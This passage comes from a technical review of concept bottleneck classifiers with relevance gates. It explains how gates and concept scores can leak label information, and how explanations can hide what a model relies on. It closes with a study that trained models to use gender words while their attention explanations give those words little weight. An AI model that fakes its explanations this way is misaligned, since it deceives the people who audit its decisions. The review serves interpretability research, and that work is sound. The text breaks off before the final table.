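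Random errors in the labels did little harm because they cancelled out during training, but systematic errors don't cancel out. If the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" score is trained to respond to water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the map stays faithful despite wrong labels if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations. In their tests on the drawn images and on CUB, all three labelling models made errors that were correlated with the activations.

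Concept accuracy also drops when the images used to teach the concepts look different from those used in the task, and a designer can check for this difference without concept labels for the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The better it did, the more concept accuracy dropped between the sets, with a correlation above 0.9 on the drawn images and above 0.85 on CUB.

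Detecting concepts correctly does not rule out leakage. Even when concept accuracy was perfect, the trained head used extra information in the scores. The correct rule can't use that information because it doesn't adapt to the scores.

None of these models had relevance gates, but a gate trained on the label loss would learn from the same signal as the trained head. If the scores for "red" and "striped" were swapped, their gates could swap to match without raising the loss.

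Parveen and Zia compared models with and without gates, again using gates on patches. The gated model was no better at detecting concepts. Its scores correlated at 0.404 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.411 without gates. In an earlier pair of models, gating reduced the information that each concept's features carried about the other concepts. But those features also became worse at predicting their own concept, and after adjusting for this, the researchers found the reduction in only three of the five patient subsets they tested.

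## Can the choice of concepts give away the answer?

A gate that reads the whole input can pass the answer to the head through its choice of concepts, even if the concept scores contain no information. Suppose all four concept scores in the toy toxicity classifier are fixed at 1 for every comment, and the gate network has learned to recognise toxic comments by itself. It opens the gate on "insult" only for toxic comments and always keeps the other three closed. Insult has a weight of 2.0 and the bias is −1.5, so the logit is +0.5 for every toxic comment and −1.5 for every harmless one. The classifier makes no mistakes, but its explanation for every toxic comment is "insult", even if the comment contains only a threat.

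The choice of concepts can give away the answer through gate leakage, where the pattern of open gates carries information about the label beyond the values of the concepts let through. This differs from concept leakage, where the extra information is in the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypasses around the concept layer as another source of leakage, and a gate that reads the whole input is in effect a narrow bypass.

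Hard gates can also give away the answer, even when there are many classes. Eight on/off gates have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of the 200 bird species in CUB its own. A linear head can decode these patterns if, for each species, it has a weight of 2 on every gate that is open in that species' pattern, a weight of 0 on the others, and a bias of minus the number of open gates. When all concept scores are 1, the correct species' logit then exceeds any other species' logit by the number of gates on which their patterns differ.

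### When a selection leaks

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave a formal definition for explanations that select parts of an input. Applied to concepts, with S as the set of open concepts and c_S as their scores, a gate leaks if

P(label | c_S = a, the gate opened S) ≠ P(label | c_S = a)

for selections that occur in practice. In words, the label still depends on which concepts the gate selected, even after their values are known. If 10% of comments are toxic in the example above, an insult score of 1 leaves the probability of "toxic" at 10%, because every comment has that score. Knowing that the gate opened raises it to 100%.

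One of their examples is less extreme. The input is three random bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. The explanation shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. Someone who knows only that a = 1 should give the label a 0.7 probability of being 1, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who also knows the rule for which bit is shown can infer that c is 1, even though the explanation never shows c, and raise the probability to 0.9.

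Here the explanation does show the information that matters, as a relevance gate is supposed to. A gate that reads the text might open "identity mention" for "You are a bloody Catholic idiot" but not for "Speaking as a Catholic, you are a bloody idiot". The open gate then signals to the head that the comment attacks a group, which none of the four scores records. Puli and colleagues don't discuss concept gates, but their definition implies that this gate leaks if the label depends on the target of the insult. A gate that uses context missing from the concept scores will usually leak to some extent, so the important question is how much of the prediction depends on the leak.

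Deletion tests can miss the problem completely. In the three-bit example, the two bits left after removing the chosen one contain no information about the label, so ROAR and FRESH, two tests that measure what remains after deletion, give this explanation the best possible score. Puli and colleagues based another score, STRIPE-X, on the extra information carried by the selection, about 0.15 bits in this example. In one application, they found that a language model's explanations of film reviews encoded the sentiment even when the prompt asked for explanations that didn't.

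### One pixel is enough

Researchers first noticed the problem in feature selection, where one network (the selector) chooses parts of each input and another (the predictor) classifies from those parts alone. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined methods that train the two networks together, much as a concept classifier trains its gates and head. One of them, L2X, classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly from a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector had identified the digit itself and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose.

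They also proved that training favours this behaviour. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the loss penalises each selected feature, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. CUB has more attributes than species, so a concept gate would have enough attributes to encode each species by selecting a different one. The penalty that shortens the explanation would also favour this code.

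To keep the choice of features from giving away the answer, REAL-X trains its predictor on random selections that keep each feature with probability one half. Because these selections don't depend on the input, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features were kept. The selector then learns to choose features from which this predictor can classify well. EVAL-X tests a selection method by training a separate evaluator on random selections and measuring how well that evaluator predicts from the features the method selects.

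| Method, on handwritten digits | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance. Two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest x-rays by whether the selections showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08.

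The drawback is that the predictor has to handle every possible selection, including many that the selector will never make. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE on three synthetic datasets (2.6% to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.1% to 3.1% for INVASE). A similar remedy for a concept classifier would be to train the head with random gates, then freeze it before training the real gates.

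Jethani and colleagues warn that when a network outputs the weights of a new linear model for each input, it can encode the label in those weights. Self-explaining neural networks have this structure.

### Choosing evidence to fit the answer

Training the predictor separately prevents it from learning a code, but the selector still has access to the whole input and can use it to choose which evidence the predictor receives. In the three-bit example, a predictor trained on random selections guesses, with 70% confidence, that the label equals the one bit it receives. If the selector sends bit a when c is 1 and bit b when c is 0, these guesses are right 90% of the time, compared with at most 70% if it always sends the same bit.

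EVAL-X doesn't rule this out either. Puli and colleagues proved that if explanations can be any length, only those free of encoding can get the best EVAL-X score. But among explanations that show a single bit, the leaking one is among the best-scoring. This is a serious limitation for relevance gates, which are meant to keep the list of concepts short.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that REAL-X leaks in practice. They built a problem with ten yes-or-no features and closely approximated the lowest error that any method could reach without leakage for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had lower error than this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten.

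Another of their examples shows how little a leaking selection needs to reveal. The label is the sum of two random bits:

| First bit | Second bit | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First bit = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second bit = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second bit = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each message goes with only one label, so a predictor that has learned the code is always right. Without the code, "first bit = 1" is consistent with a sum of either 1 or 2.

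They proved that a selector avoids leakage only if the probability of each selection depends on nothing but the values of the features it selects. Their method, sequential unmasking without reversion, meets this condition by selecting features in rounds. Each choice uses only the values already revealed, and the method can't remove a feature it has selected. A toxicity classifier built this way might always reveal the insult score first, reveal "identity mention" only if that score is high, and then stop. The words in the text could affect which concept it reveals next only through the scores already revealed.

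The method must choose the first feature before any of the input has been revealed. It may learn which feature is best to start with, but that feature stays on the list even for inputs where it is irrelevant. Each round also needs another run of the selector, so long lists are slow to produce. On one synthetic task, 20% of the selected features were irrelevant. Even so, the method predicted better on that task than the four methods that leak, perhaps because leakage gives a model more ways to overfit.

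The condition set by Oosterhuis and colleagues may be stricter than a concept bottleneck needs. The threshold gate of Schrodi and colleagues closes "threat" when the threat score is low, so a closed gate shows that the score is low even though the explanation leaves it out. This is leakage by Oosterhuis and colleagues' definition, but the information comes from a named concept, and the explanation could include it by listing closed concepts with their scores. A gate that takes the whole image as input, however, can pass on information that isn't in any of the concept scores. None of the work on feature selection tests either kind of concept gate, so this distinction is an inference from the definitions.

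### Random values instead of zeros

A closed gate usually replaces a value with zero, and the zero can itself become a signal. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) illustrates this with a café whose profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when it is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature matters every day because it determines which drinks count, so the paper calls it a switch feature.

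A selector and predictor trained together can leave temperature out of the explanation on every warm day. The selector replaces the temperature with 0, and the predictor learns that 0 means "warm". The predictions are just as good, because temperature matters only by being above or below 20°C. The explanation is one item shorter on warm days, so the penalty and the total loss are lower than if the selector always included temperature. Ellinson and colleagues proved that the usual loss can reward this kind of leakage whenever a feature matters only through the range it falls in. Training may still fail to find the leaking solution.

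In their experiments, the sign of an eleventh feature decided which of two formulas produced the label. Each sign occurred half the time, so a method that leaked the answer through its choice of features could omit the eleventh feature on at least half of the inputs without losing accuracy. INVASE included it on about 51% of inputs and L2X on about 58%. The median inclusion rate was 100% for both REAL-X and Hide&Seek.

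This doesn't contradict the finding that REAL-X leaks. Its predictor never learns what a blank means, so it needs the switch to be visible. The test checks whether the switch is on the list, but not whether the selector chose the other features to fit the answer.

Hide&Seek trains both networks together but replaces hidden values with random ones:

input to predictor = m · x + (1 − m) · x̂

Here m is a soft gate between 0 and 1, x is the real value, and x̂ is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data. If the gate hides the temperature, the predictor receives some other plausible temperature instead of a 0, so its input doesn't show that anything is missing. Training and testing took about 5 seconds on the synthetic data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X.

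The guarantee against leakage holds only if the gates are hard and the replacement values fit the features that remain visible, but Hide&Seek uses soft gates and draws each replacement value independently. It could therefore combine a temperature of 30°C with high sales of hot chocolate, and a predictor could learn to recognise such combinations as artificial. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign of this, even when the features were strongly correlated. Still, on highly correlated credit-card records with artificial labels, 28% to 39% of the features the method selected in the three tasks with a switch were irrelevant.

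Random replacement would also remove one advantage of a hard concept gate, because a closed gate would no longer contribute exactly zero. In the toy classifier, where "threat" has a weight of 3.0, closing its gate on a harmless comment could substitute a score of 0.95 from another comment and add 2.85 to the logit.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong attributes

The most direct evidence about concept gates comes from *Clarity*, in which Panousis and Marcos checked the selected concepts against human labels on CUB, which has 312 attributes, and SUN, which has 14,340 scene photographs and 102 attributes. They compared L1, L0 (hard concrete) and Bernoulli gates, all computed from the CLIP embedding of the whole image.

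Some models took their concept scores from CLIP's similarity between the photograph and the attribute's name. Others used an attribute predictor, a linear layer trained on human labels for each photograph. The researchers measured the quality of the scores by AUC, the chance that a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the AUC on CUB was 0.540 for the similarities and 0.882 for the trained predictor. On SUN, the figures were 0.748 and 0.953.

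Their measure, also called Clarity, combines three numbers: accuracy, sparsity (the share of concepts switched off), and concept precision (the share of selected concepts that human annotators marked as present). It is the harmonic mean of the three:

Clarity = 3 / (1/accuracy + 1/sparsity + 1/precision)

A low value in any of the three measures pulls the combined score down sharply. The L0 gates with CLIP scores on CUB have an accuracy of 0.766, a sparsity of 0.838 and a precision of 0.148, which combine to give 0.32. The ordinary average would be 0.58.

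For each model, they chose the threshold for an open gate that gave the highest Clarity. The table shows the results with ViT-B/16.

| Scores | Gate | CUB: concepts open | CUB: precision | CUB: accuracy | SUN: concepts open | SUN: precision | SUN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 6 | 0.181 | 58.7% | 19 | 0.153 | 55.4% |
| CLIP | L0 | 51 | 0.148 | 76.6% | 44 | 0.101 | 60.5% |
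| CLIP | Bernoulli | 14 | 0.196 | 69.7% | 28 | 0.133 | 56.5% |
| Trained predictor | L1 | 23 | 0.444 | 71.2% | 19 | 0.227 | 51.6% |
| Trained predictor | L0 | 56 | 0.331 | 73.5% | 22 | 0.258 | 54.9% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 12 | 0.527 | 69.6% | 14 | 0.327 | 52.2% |

The most accurate model on each dataset also had the lowest precision. On CUB, the L0 gates with CLIP scores reached 76.6% accuracy, but only about one in seven of the concepts they selected was present. For a photograph of a cactus wren, these gates selected 27 attributes, of which two were correct. The Bernoulli gates with the trained predictor selected 12, of which six were correct.

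A gate that opens at random has a precision equal to the share of attributes normally present in a photograph, so a precision figure means little without that share. Panousis and Marcos don't state it, but their other figures imply that it averages about 10% for CUB photographs and 6.6% for SUN photographs. The L0 gates with CLIP scores are therefore only about one and a half times as precise as random selection on both datasets. Of the 51 concepts they open on a bird photograph, about seven or eight are present, compared with about five for a random choice. The Bernoulli gates with the trained predictor are about five times as precise as random selection.

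Binary accuracy, the share of all attributes for which the gate is right, barely reflects these differences, because a model that never opened a gate would score about 90%. With L1 gates on CUB, the CLIP model scored 88.2% and the predictor model 89.1%, although the predictor model was more than twice as precise.

Low precision means that most of the selected attributes don't describe the photograph, so a list that presents them as visible features would be wrong. It doesn't by itself prove that the gates leak, because the absence of an attribute can be real evidence about a species, and precision counts an open gate on an absent attribute as a mistake.

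The training procedure also makes leakage possible. Panousis and Marcos retrain the head after freezing the gates, so the head can learn to use the gate pattern itself as a clue to the species. They don't test whether this happens. REAL-X, by contrast, keeps the selector's patterns away from the predictor during training.

### What people trusted

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people, recruited online and not required to know about birds, to judge the models. Each person saw 30 lists, each showing the active concepts for one photograph. A concept's contribution was green if it supported the model's classification and red if it opposed it. From the list alone, the person rated whether the classification was correct, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score was the average of its ratings.

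Trust scores averaged 0.79 for models that used the trained predictor and −0.03 for those that used CLIP scores. Across models, trust had a correlation of 0.975 with Clarity, 0.940 with precision alone and −0.47 with accuracy.

The researchers sampled from a pool of 800 cases based on 100 photographs, which implies that these correlations come from only eight models. With eight data points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation with Clarity runs from about 0.86 to nearly 1, and the one for precision from 0.70 to 0.99. The study therefore can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The models also fall into two groups, one with high Clarity and trust and the other with low values of both, which alone would produce a strong correlation.

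People can trust an explanation even when it is unfaithful. In the toy classifier with constant scores, the explanation "insult" would look convincing for most toxic comments, even though the insult score did not affect which comments the classifier flagged.

### Could the scores already hold the answer?

A classifier can also make accurate predictions from the wrong attributes without gate leakage. The concept scores may already contain information about the species, which would let the head recognise a bird whatever the concepts are called. The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), which used only models without gates.

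To test how well the human labels alone could identify a species, they first trained several classifiers on the annotators' labels for each photograph, using the 112 attributes common in this research. The best reached 37.5% accuracy. A model using concept scores could legitimately do better, because a single annotator labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a graded score can contain real visual detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But many concept bottlenecks report far higher accuracy, at 70% or more.

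They then trained networks to predict only the concepts, froze the concept scores, and fitted a linear classifier to them. The networks differed in how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on.

| Part of the photograph available to each score | Species accuracy from the scores | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of it | 72% | 95.8% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
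| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

When computed from most of the photograph, the scores identified the species about twice as often as the human labels did, and rounding them to yes or no made almost no difference. Training on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels helps to explain this, because those labels reward a network for recognising the species and agreed with the annotator's judgement of the individual photograph only about 82% of the time.

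Small patches didn't fully solve the problem. When Saralajew and colleagues traced each score to the patch that produced it, they found that scores for body, wing and tail attributes often came from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on labels for individual photographs made this less common. Letting the label loss adjust the scores raised species accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. They caution that the networks may differ in more than patch size, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect exactly.

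They didn't test CLIP scores, but the same probably holds for them. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding, and enough such sums usually preserve the class information even if the weights are random. Schmalwasser and colleagues found this in experiments, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves it for classes that a linear classifier can separate. So CLIP's scores can help predict the species even though they hardly track the bird attributes (AUC 0.54). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports strong leakage in label-free models, whose heads use class information in the continuous concept scores.

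*Clarity* directly supports this explanation. One of its comparison models, a label-free concept bottleneck without learned gates for each photograph, reached 74.2% accuracy with about 32 active concepts (those that contributed enough to the predicted species) and a precision of 0.151. A model can therefore combine high accuracy with a precision of about 0.15 without relevance gates.

Other comparisons in *Clarity* suggest that the gates also contribute. The table shows CUB results with ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP. In the rows without gates, the model chooses concepts by their scores alone, and the researchers retrained the head for each threshold.

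| Scores | How the model chooses concepts | Concepts open | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 highest scores | 16 | 0.192 | 34.2% |
| CLIP | Bernoulli gates | 14 | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| CLIP | 64 highest scores | 64 | 0.141 | 50.6% |
| CLIP | L0 gates | 51 | 0.153 | 83.2% |
| Trained predictor | Scores above 0.5 | 20 | 0.653 | 61.7% |
| Trained predictor | Bernoulli gates | 11 | 0.538 | 77.5% |
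| Trained predictor | Scores above 0.0001 | 298 | 0.106 | 81.1% |

With CLIP scores, Bernoulli gates gave more than twice the accuracy of a fixed-length list with about as many concepts and almost the same precision. With the trained predictor, the gates let through about half as many concepts as the 0.5 threshold, and a smaller share of those concepts was correct, but accuracy was 16 points higher. One would expect both results if the pattern of open gates helped to identify the species, as it may have done in the earlier Concept Discovery Models.

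However, the highest scores aren't necessarily the most useful. CLIP may give some attribute names high similarities for almost every bird, and a learned gate can skip them without leaking anything. The last row shows that the predictor's scores, taken together, are enough for 81.1% accuracy, so the 77.5% reached with gates doesn't require information from outside the scores.

Both kinds of leakage probably occur in these models, but Panousis and Marcos don't separate them, and the size of each is unknown. To measure what the gate pattern carries by itself, one could set every open concept's score to 1, retrain the head and see how many species it still recognises, but *Clarity* doesn't report such a test.

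## How can a classifier rely on a concept whose gate is closed?

A closed gate removes only the concept's own term from the logit. The concept can still affect the prediction by opening another concept's gate, by raising another concept's score, or through a path that bypasses the concept layer. With soft gates, hundreds of contributions too small to list can together determine the prediction. Developers can also train a model to report low importance for something it uses.

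### Through another concept's gate

Suppose the gates read the concept scores. With c as the whole list of scores, the logit is

logit = b + Σ_k w_k · g_k(c) · c_k

Raising one score, c_j, changes concept j's own term and also moves every gate that reads c_j. By the product rule, the total effect per unit of c_j is

w_j · g_j + Σ_k w_k · c_k · ∂g_k/∂c_j

The term before the sum is the direct effect, which is zero when concept j's gate is closed. The sum runs over all concepts, including j, because raising a concept's score can open that concept's own gate. A list of contributions includes these indirect effects under the names of the concepts whose gates moved.

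In the toy toxicity classifier, suppose the identity-mention gate is always 0 and the insult gate is σ(−1 + 4 × identity mention). The insult score is 0.9, its weight is 2.0, and the other terms are unchanged.

| | Identity mention = 0 | Identity mention = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Insult gate | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Contribution of insult | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Contribution of identity mention | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | −0.83 | 0.23 |
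| Probability of "toxic" | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The identity mention raises the logit by 1.06, enough to change the classification from harmless to toxic, but its reported contribution stays at 0. A moderator checking whether religion affected the decision would see only a larger contribution from "insult".

The size of this effect depends on the insult score. If that score were 0.05, the same identity mention would raise the logit by only 0.06. The designer may well want this behaviour, since an insult aimed at a religious group is worse than the same insult alone. But the explanation wrongly attributes the whole increase to the insult.

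The total-effect formula describes small changes and can mislead for large ones. At an identity score of 0.7, the slope is 0.88, which implies that the logit would drop by 0.61 if the score fell to 0. It actually drops by 1.06. Hard gates make the problem worse. If the insult gate jumped from 0 to 1 when the identity score passed 0.5, the slope would be zero on both sides of the jump, even though removing the identity mention would lower the logit by 1.8. Finding the effect of a large change requires recomputing the gates and the logit.

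In the text classifiers of Ranjbar and colleagues, each gate can respond to every concept's score, so a concept whose own gate is closed could still affect the prediction through other concepts' gates. The trained models may not rely on concepts in this way, because the weights linking one concept's score to another's gate could be close to zero. The paper's deletion test can't show whether they do, because it removes concepts only after the gates have acted.

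If a gate reads the text instead of the scores, overwriting the identity score moves no gate, so every ∂g_k/∂c_j is zero. The words "as a Catholic" can still open the insult gate directly. To include this effect, let z measure how strongly the comment itself refers to an identity group. The effect of z on the logit is

Σ_k w_k · (c_k · ∂g_k/∂z + g_k · ∂c_k/∂z)

The first term in the brackets covers changes in the gates, and the second covers changes in the scores. A concept can therefore affect the prediction even if every gate stays fixed.

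### Through another concept's score

Suppose the classifier scores "insult" at 0.7 for a comment without an identity mention and at 0.9 for the same comment with one. With the insult gate at 0.95 and a weight of 2.0, the mention adds 0.38 to the logit. Closing the identity gate doesn't prevent this concept leakage, because the information arrives in the insult score.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms of it. They measure concepts-task leakage, or extra information about the label, with the same formula as Moreau and colleagues, averaged over concepts. In interconcept leakage, two scores share more information than the true concepts do:

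max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) · H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) · H(c_j)))

Here ĉ is the model's score, c is the true concept, I is mutual information and H is entropy. Suppose all the entropies are 1 bit, the true values of "insult" and "identity mention" share 0.05 bits, and the model's scores for them share 0.25 bits. The interconcept leakage is then 0.20. This form of leakage would let "insult" stand in for "identity mention" when that concept's gate is closed, though the measure doesn't show whether the head uses the shared information.

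Parisini and colleagues show how leakage develops in a simple task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is "yes" if either is present. They varied λ, the weight on concept errors in joint training. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label, even though concept accuracy was about the same as in a model without leakage. At λ = 0.01, the first concept's scores followed the label more closely than the concept itself.

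They then compared pairs of models that looked equally good by ordinary measures. They gave each head the true concept values, and the last column of the table shows how far its accuracy fell short of that of a head trained on true values from the start.

| Dataset | Type of concept score | λ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (synthetic table) | Probability | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
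| TabularToy | Raw logit | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites (drawn shapes) | Raw logit | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | Raw logit | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes (drawn scenes) | Probability | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Probability | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last row, the model scored every concept correctly, but its head had learned to rely on small differences between scores that all counted as correct. Replacing the scores with true values of exactly 0 or 1 removed those differences, and accuracy collapsed.

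Both kinds of leakage predicted this shortfall, though interconcept leakage did so less consistently. Across eight settings, including CUB and a collection of skin-lesion images, the shortfall's correlation with concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Its correlation with interconcept leakage ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was statistically significant in only five settings.

None of these models had relevance gates, but two of the causes that Parisini and colleagues identified are relevant to gating. When they removed useful concepts from the vocabulary, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. A closed gate also withholds a concept from the head, so a penalty that closes the gate on a useful concept may lead the model to store the same information in another concept's score.

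Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the label depended on a combination of concepts that a linear head couldn't represent. A gate that takes the other concepts' scores as input can represent some combinations, such as an insult together with an identity mention. It might reduce this kind of leakage, but it would also let a concept affect the prediction through another concept's gate.

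Stricter concept training, set by a higher λ, reduced leakage in ordinary concept bottlenecks to a minimum above zero. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and their vectors carried more information about other concepts as concept training became stricter. Parisini and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that these models classified CUB birds about equally well after researchers had removed up to 90% of the concepts.

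*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a way to measure leakage in concepts that should be irrelevant. The method sorts concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first, then trains two simple classifiers on the first few, one using the true values and the other using the model's scores. If the first classifier has an F1 score of 0.2 and the second has 0.7, the gap is 0.5, and the model's scores for these concepts contain information about the label that the true values don't.

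### Gender in a list of objects

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bottleneck made of neutral concepts keeps a sensitive attribute out of the prediction. They used 20,792 photographs of people performing 200 actions, such as frying or pedalling. A language model proposed the concepts, most of them objects or places such as "kettle" and "beach", and CLIP scored them.

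Bias amplification is how much better one can guess a person's gender from the model's predicted actions than from the true actions, once enough random errors are added to the true actions to match the model's performance. It was 8.68 percentage points for a classifier that used CLIP's image embedding directly and 8.19 with the concept bottleneck, even though most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender. Accuracy fell from 44.1% to 41.5% with the bottleneck.

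To see which concept scores carried information about gender, Tong and colleagues trained a head to predict gender from them. Some of the highest weights were on clothing concepts, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse". Others were on "clay", "a mat" and "a goal".

They then removed the concepts most associated with gender and retrained the head, but the model became no fairer. They suspect the new head learned to infer gender from the remaining scores. When they instead kept the old head and set the concepts to zero only at test time, bias amplification fell slightly. Zeroing 50 concepts chosen by the gender classifier lowered it by 0.5 points, and zeroing 46 chosen by a language model lowered it by 0.3 points. Each change also reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

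Removing a concept is the same as closing its gate for every input, so this experiment is a fairly close test of what closing a gate can achieve. Removing the concepts has a small effect while the rest of the model stays fixed, and retraining can cancel that effect. However, Tong and colleagues did not trace which other scores replaced the removed ones. Some of the remaining bias may also come from accurate scores. If the women in the photographs are more often in kitchens than the men, a correct "kitchen" score helps to predict gender.

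### Many contributions too small to list

In the same study, 332 concepts made a non-zero contribution to the prediction for a photograph of someone frying food. The largest contributions were easy to understand and included "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". But the 307 smallest added up to about as much as the top eight. When Tong and colleagues recomputed the prediction from the top 25 concepts alone, it changed from "frying" to "cooking".

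Soft gates can hide reliance in the same way. Suppose 307 concepts each have a score of 0.5, a weight of 1 or −1, and a gate of 0.04. Each changes the logit by 0.02, and an explanation that omits gates below 0.05 would list none of them. Together they change the logit by 6.1 if their contributions all have the same sign, but typically by only about 0.35 if the signs are random. Training can align the signs whenever that improves the prediction.

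Much of the action classifier's accuracy came from these small contributions. As Tong and colleagues made the head's weights sparser, the average number of contributing concepts fell from 804 to 31, and accuracy fell from close to the direct classifier's to about 12%.

Keeping only the 30 highest concept scores for each photograph gave 37.5% accuracy. This filter is a hard gate, so the list of 30 concepts leaves out no small contributions. However, the filter doesn't prevent leakage within the remaining scores. The version used in the main comparison reached 43.4% accuracy and still had a bias amplification of 7.84 points.

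### Around the concept layer

Some models add a side channel, a path from the input to the label that doesn't pass through the concepts. If the side channel carries the identity mention, the classifier can still use it when that concept's gate is closed. The sheep-pain model of Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán had such a path, through the animal's appearance.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a side channel and measured how much the model relied on it. Their model, CREAM, splits an image network's features into two parts. One part predicts the concepts, and the other produces one number for each class, which the head combines with the concept scores. The designer also specifies which concepts may affect which classes, and the model blocks all other connections.

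One test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, with eight broad concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts don't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so even a classifier given the true concept values reaches only 60% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier given the true concepts | 60.0% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 91.2% |
| CREAM without its side channel | 57.1% |
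| CREAM with its side channel | 92.4% |
| Network without a concept layer | 92.7% |

The ordinary bottleneck has no side channel, so the 31 points by which it exceeds the true concepts must come from leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage by this surplus. This measure can miss some leakage, because a model with poor concept scores could leak information and still stay below 60%. In CREAM, the missing information reaches the label through the side channel instead, where the reliance can at least be measured.

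Blocking connections between concepts and classes removed the surplus. A version of CREAM with no side channel reached 90.3% accuracy without this restriction and about 57% with it. Each blocked connection acts as a hard global gate for one pair of concept and class. Closing these gates stopped the measurable leakage, apparently because each class could use so few scores. Closing one gate while hundreds of others stay open would not have the same effect.

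To measure reliance on the side channel, Kalampalikis and colleagues define concept channel importance (CCI) as

CCI = φ_c / (φ_c + φ_s)

where φ_c and φ_s are the shares of the model's predictive performance credited to the concepts and the side channel. They compute these shares with SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, which average how much each part adds when it is used alone and when it joins the other. Let v be the reduction in the prediction error, measured by the loss. With only two parts, the formula simplifies to

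CCI = 1/2 + (v(concepts) − v(side channel)) / (2 · v(both))

For example, if the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.2, the side channel alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.6, CCI is 0.625. Kalampalikis and colleagues require a value above 0.5, which means only that the concepts alone reduce the loss more than the side channel alone does. In this example, the side channel alone can still achieve half of the total reduction.

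CREAM limits reliance on the side channel by switching it off at random during training, which forces the head to learn to use the concepts. Switching it off more often raised CCI, which fell below 0.5 in models trained with almost no switching. Correcting concepts was also more effective when CCI was higher. When CCI is near zero, correcting a concept changes almost nothing because the prediction comes from the side channel. On the clothing images with incomplete concepts, CREAM remained about as accurate as a network without a concept layer, even when the channel was off for almost all of training.

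CCI is an average over the dataset, so a model with a high CCI can still depend on the side channel for particular inputs. In CREAM, the side channel's output varied widely for T-shirts and shirts, which the concepts don't distinguish, but was nearly constant for trousers and dresses, which they do. CCI also doesn't identify what information the channel carries. A toxicity classifier could have a CCI of 0.9 and still use its side channel mainly to detect religion.

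### Low importance on purpose

Before relevance gates became common, researchers had trained models to use a feature while assigning it low importance. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) did this with attention weights in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. These weights determine how much each word counts in a weighted average of the text, and many researchers treated a high weight as a sign of the word's importance.

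The method adds one term to the training loss:

−λ · log(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on a chosen set of words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and λ is the strength of the penalty. If half of the attention is on those words, the penalty is 0.69λ. At 1%, it is only 0.01λ. The label loss still rewards the model for using the words, so training favours a model that uses them without giving them much attention.

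The table shows results for a recurrent network that reads the text one word at a time in both directions. For the task of telling physicians from surgeons, Pruthi and colleagues made the data strongly unbalanced by gender so that gender words would improve accuracy.

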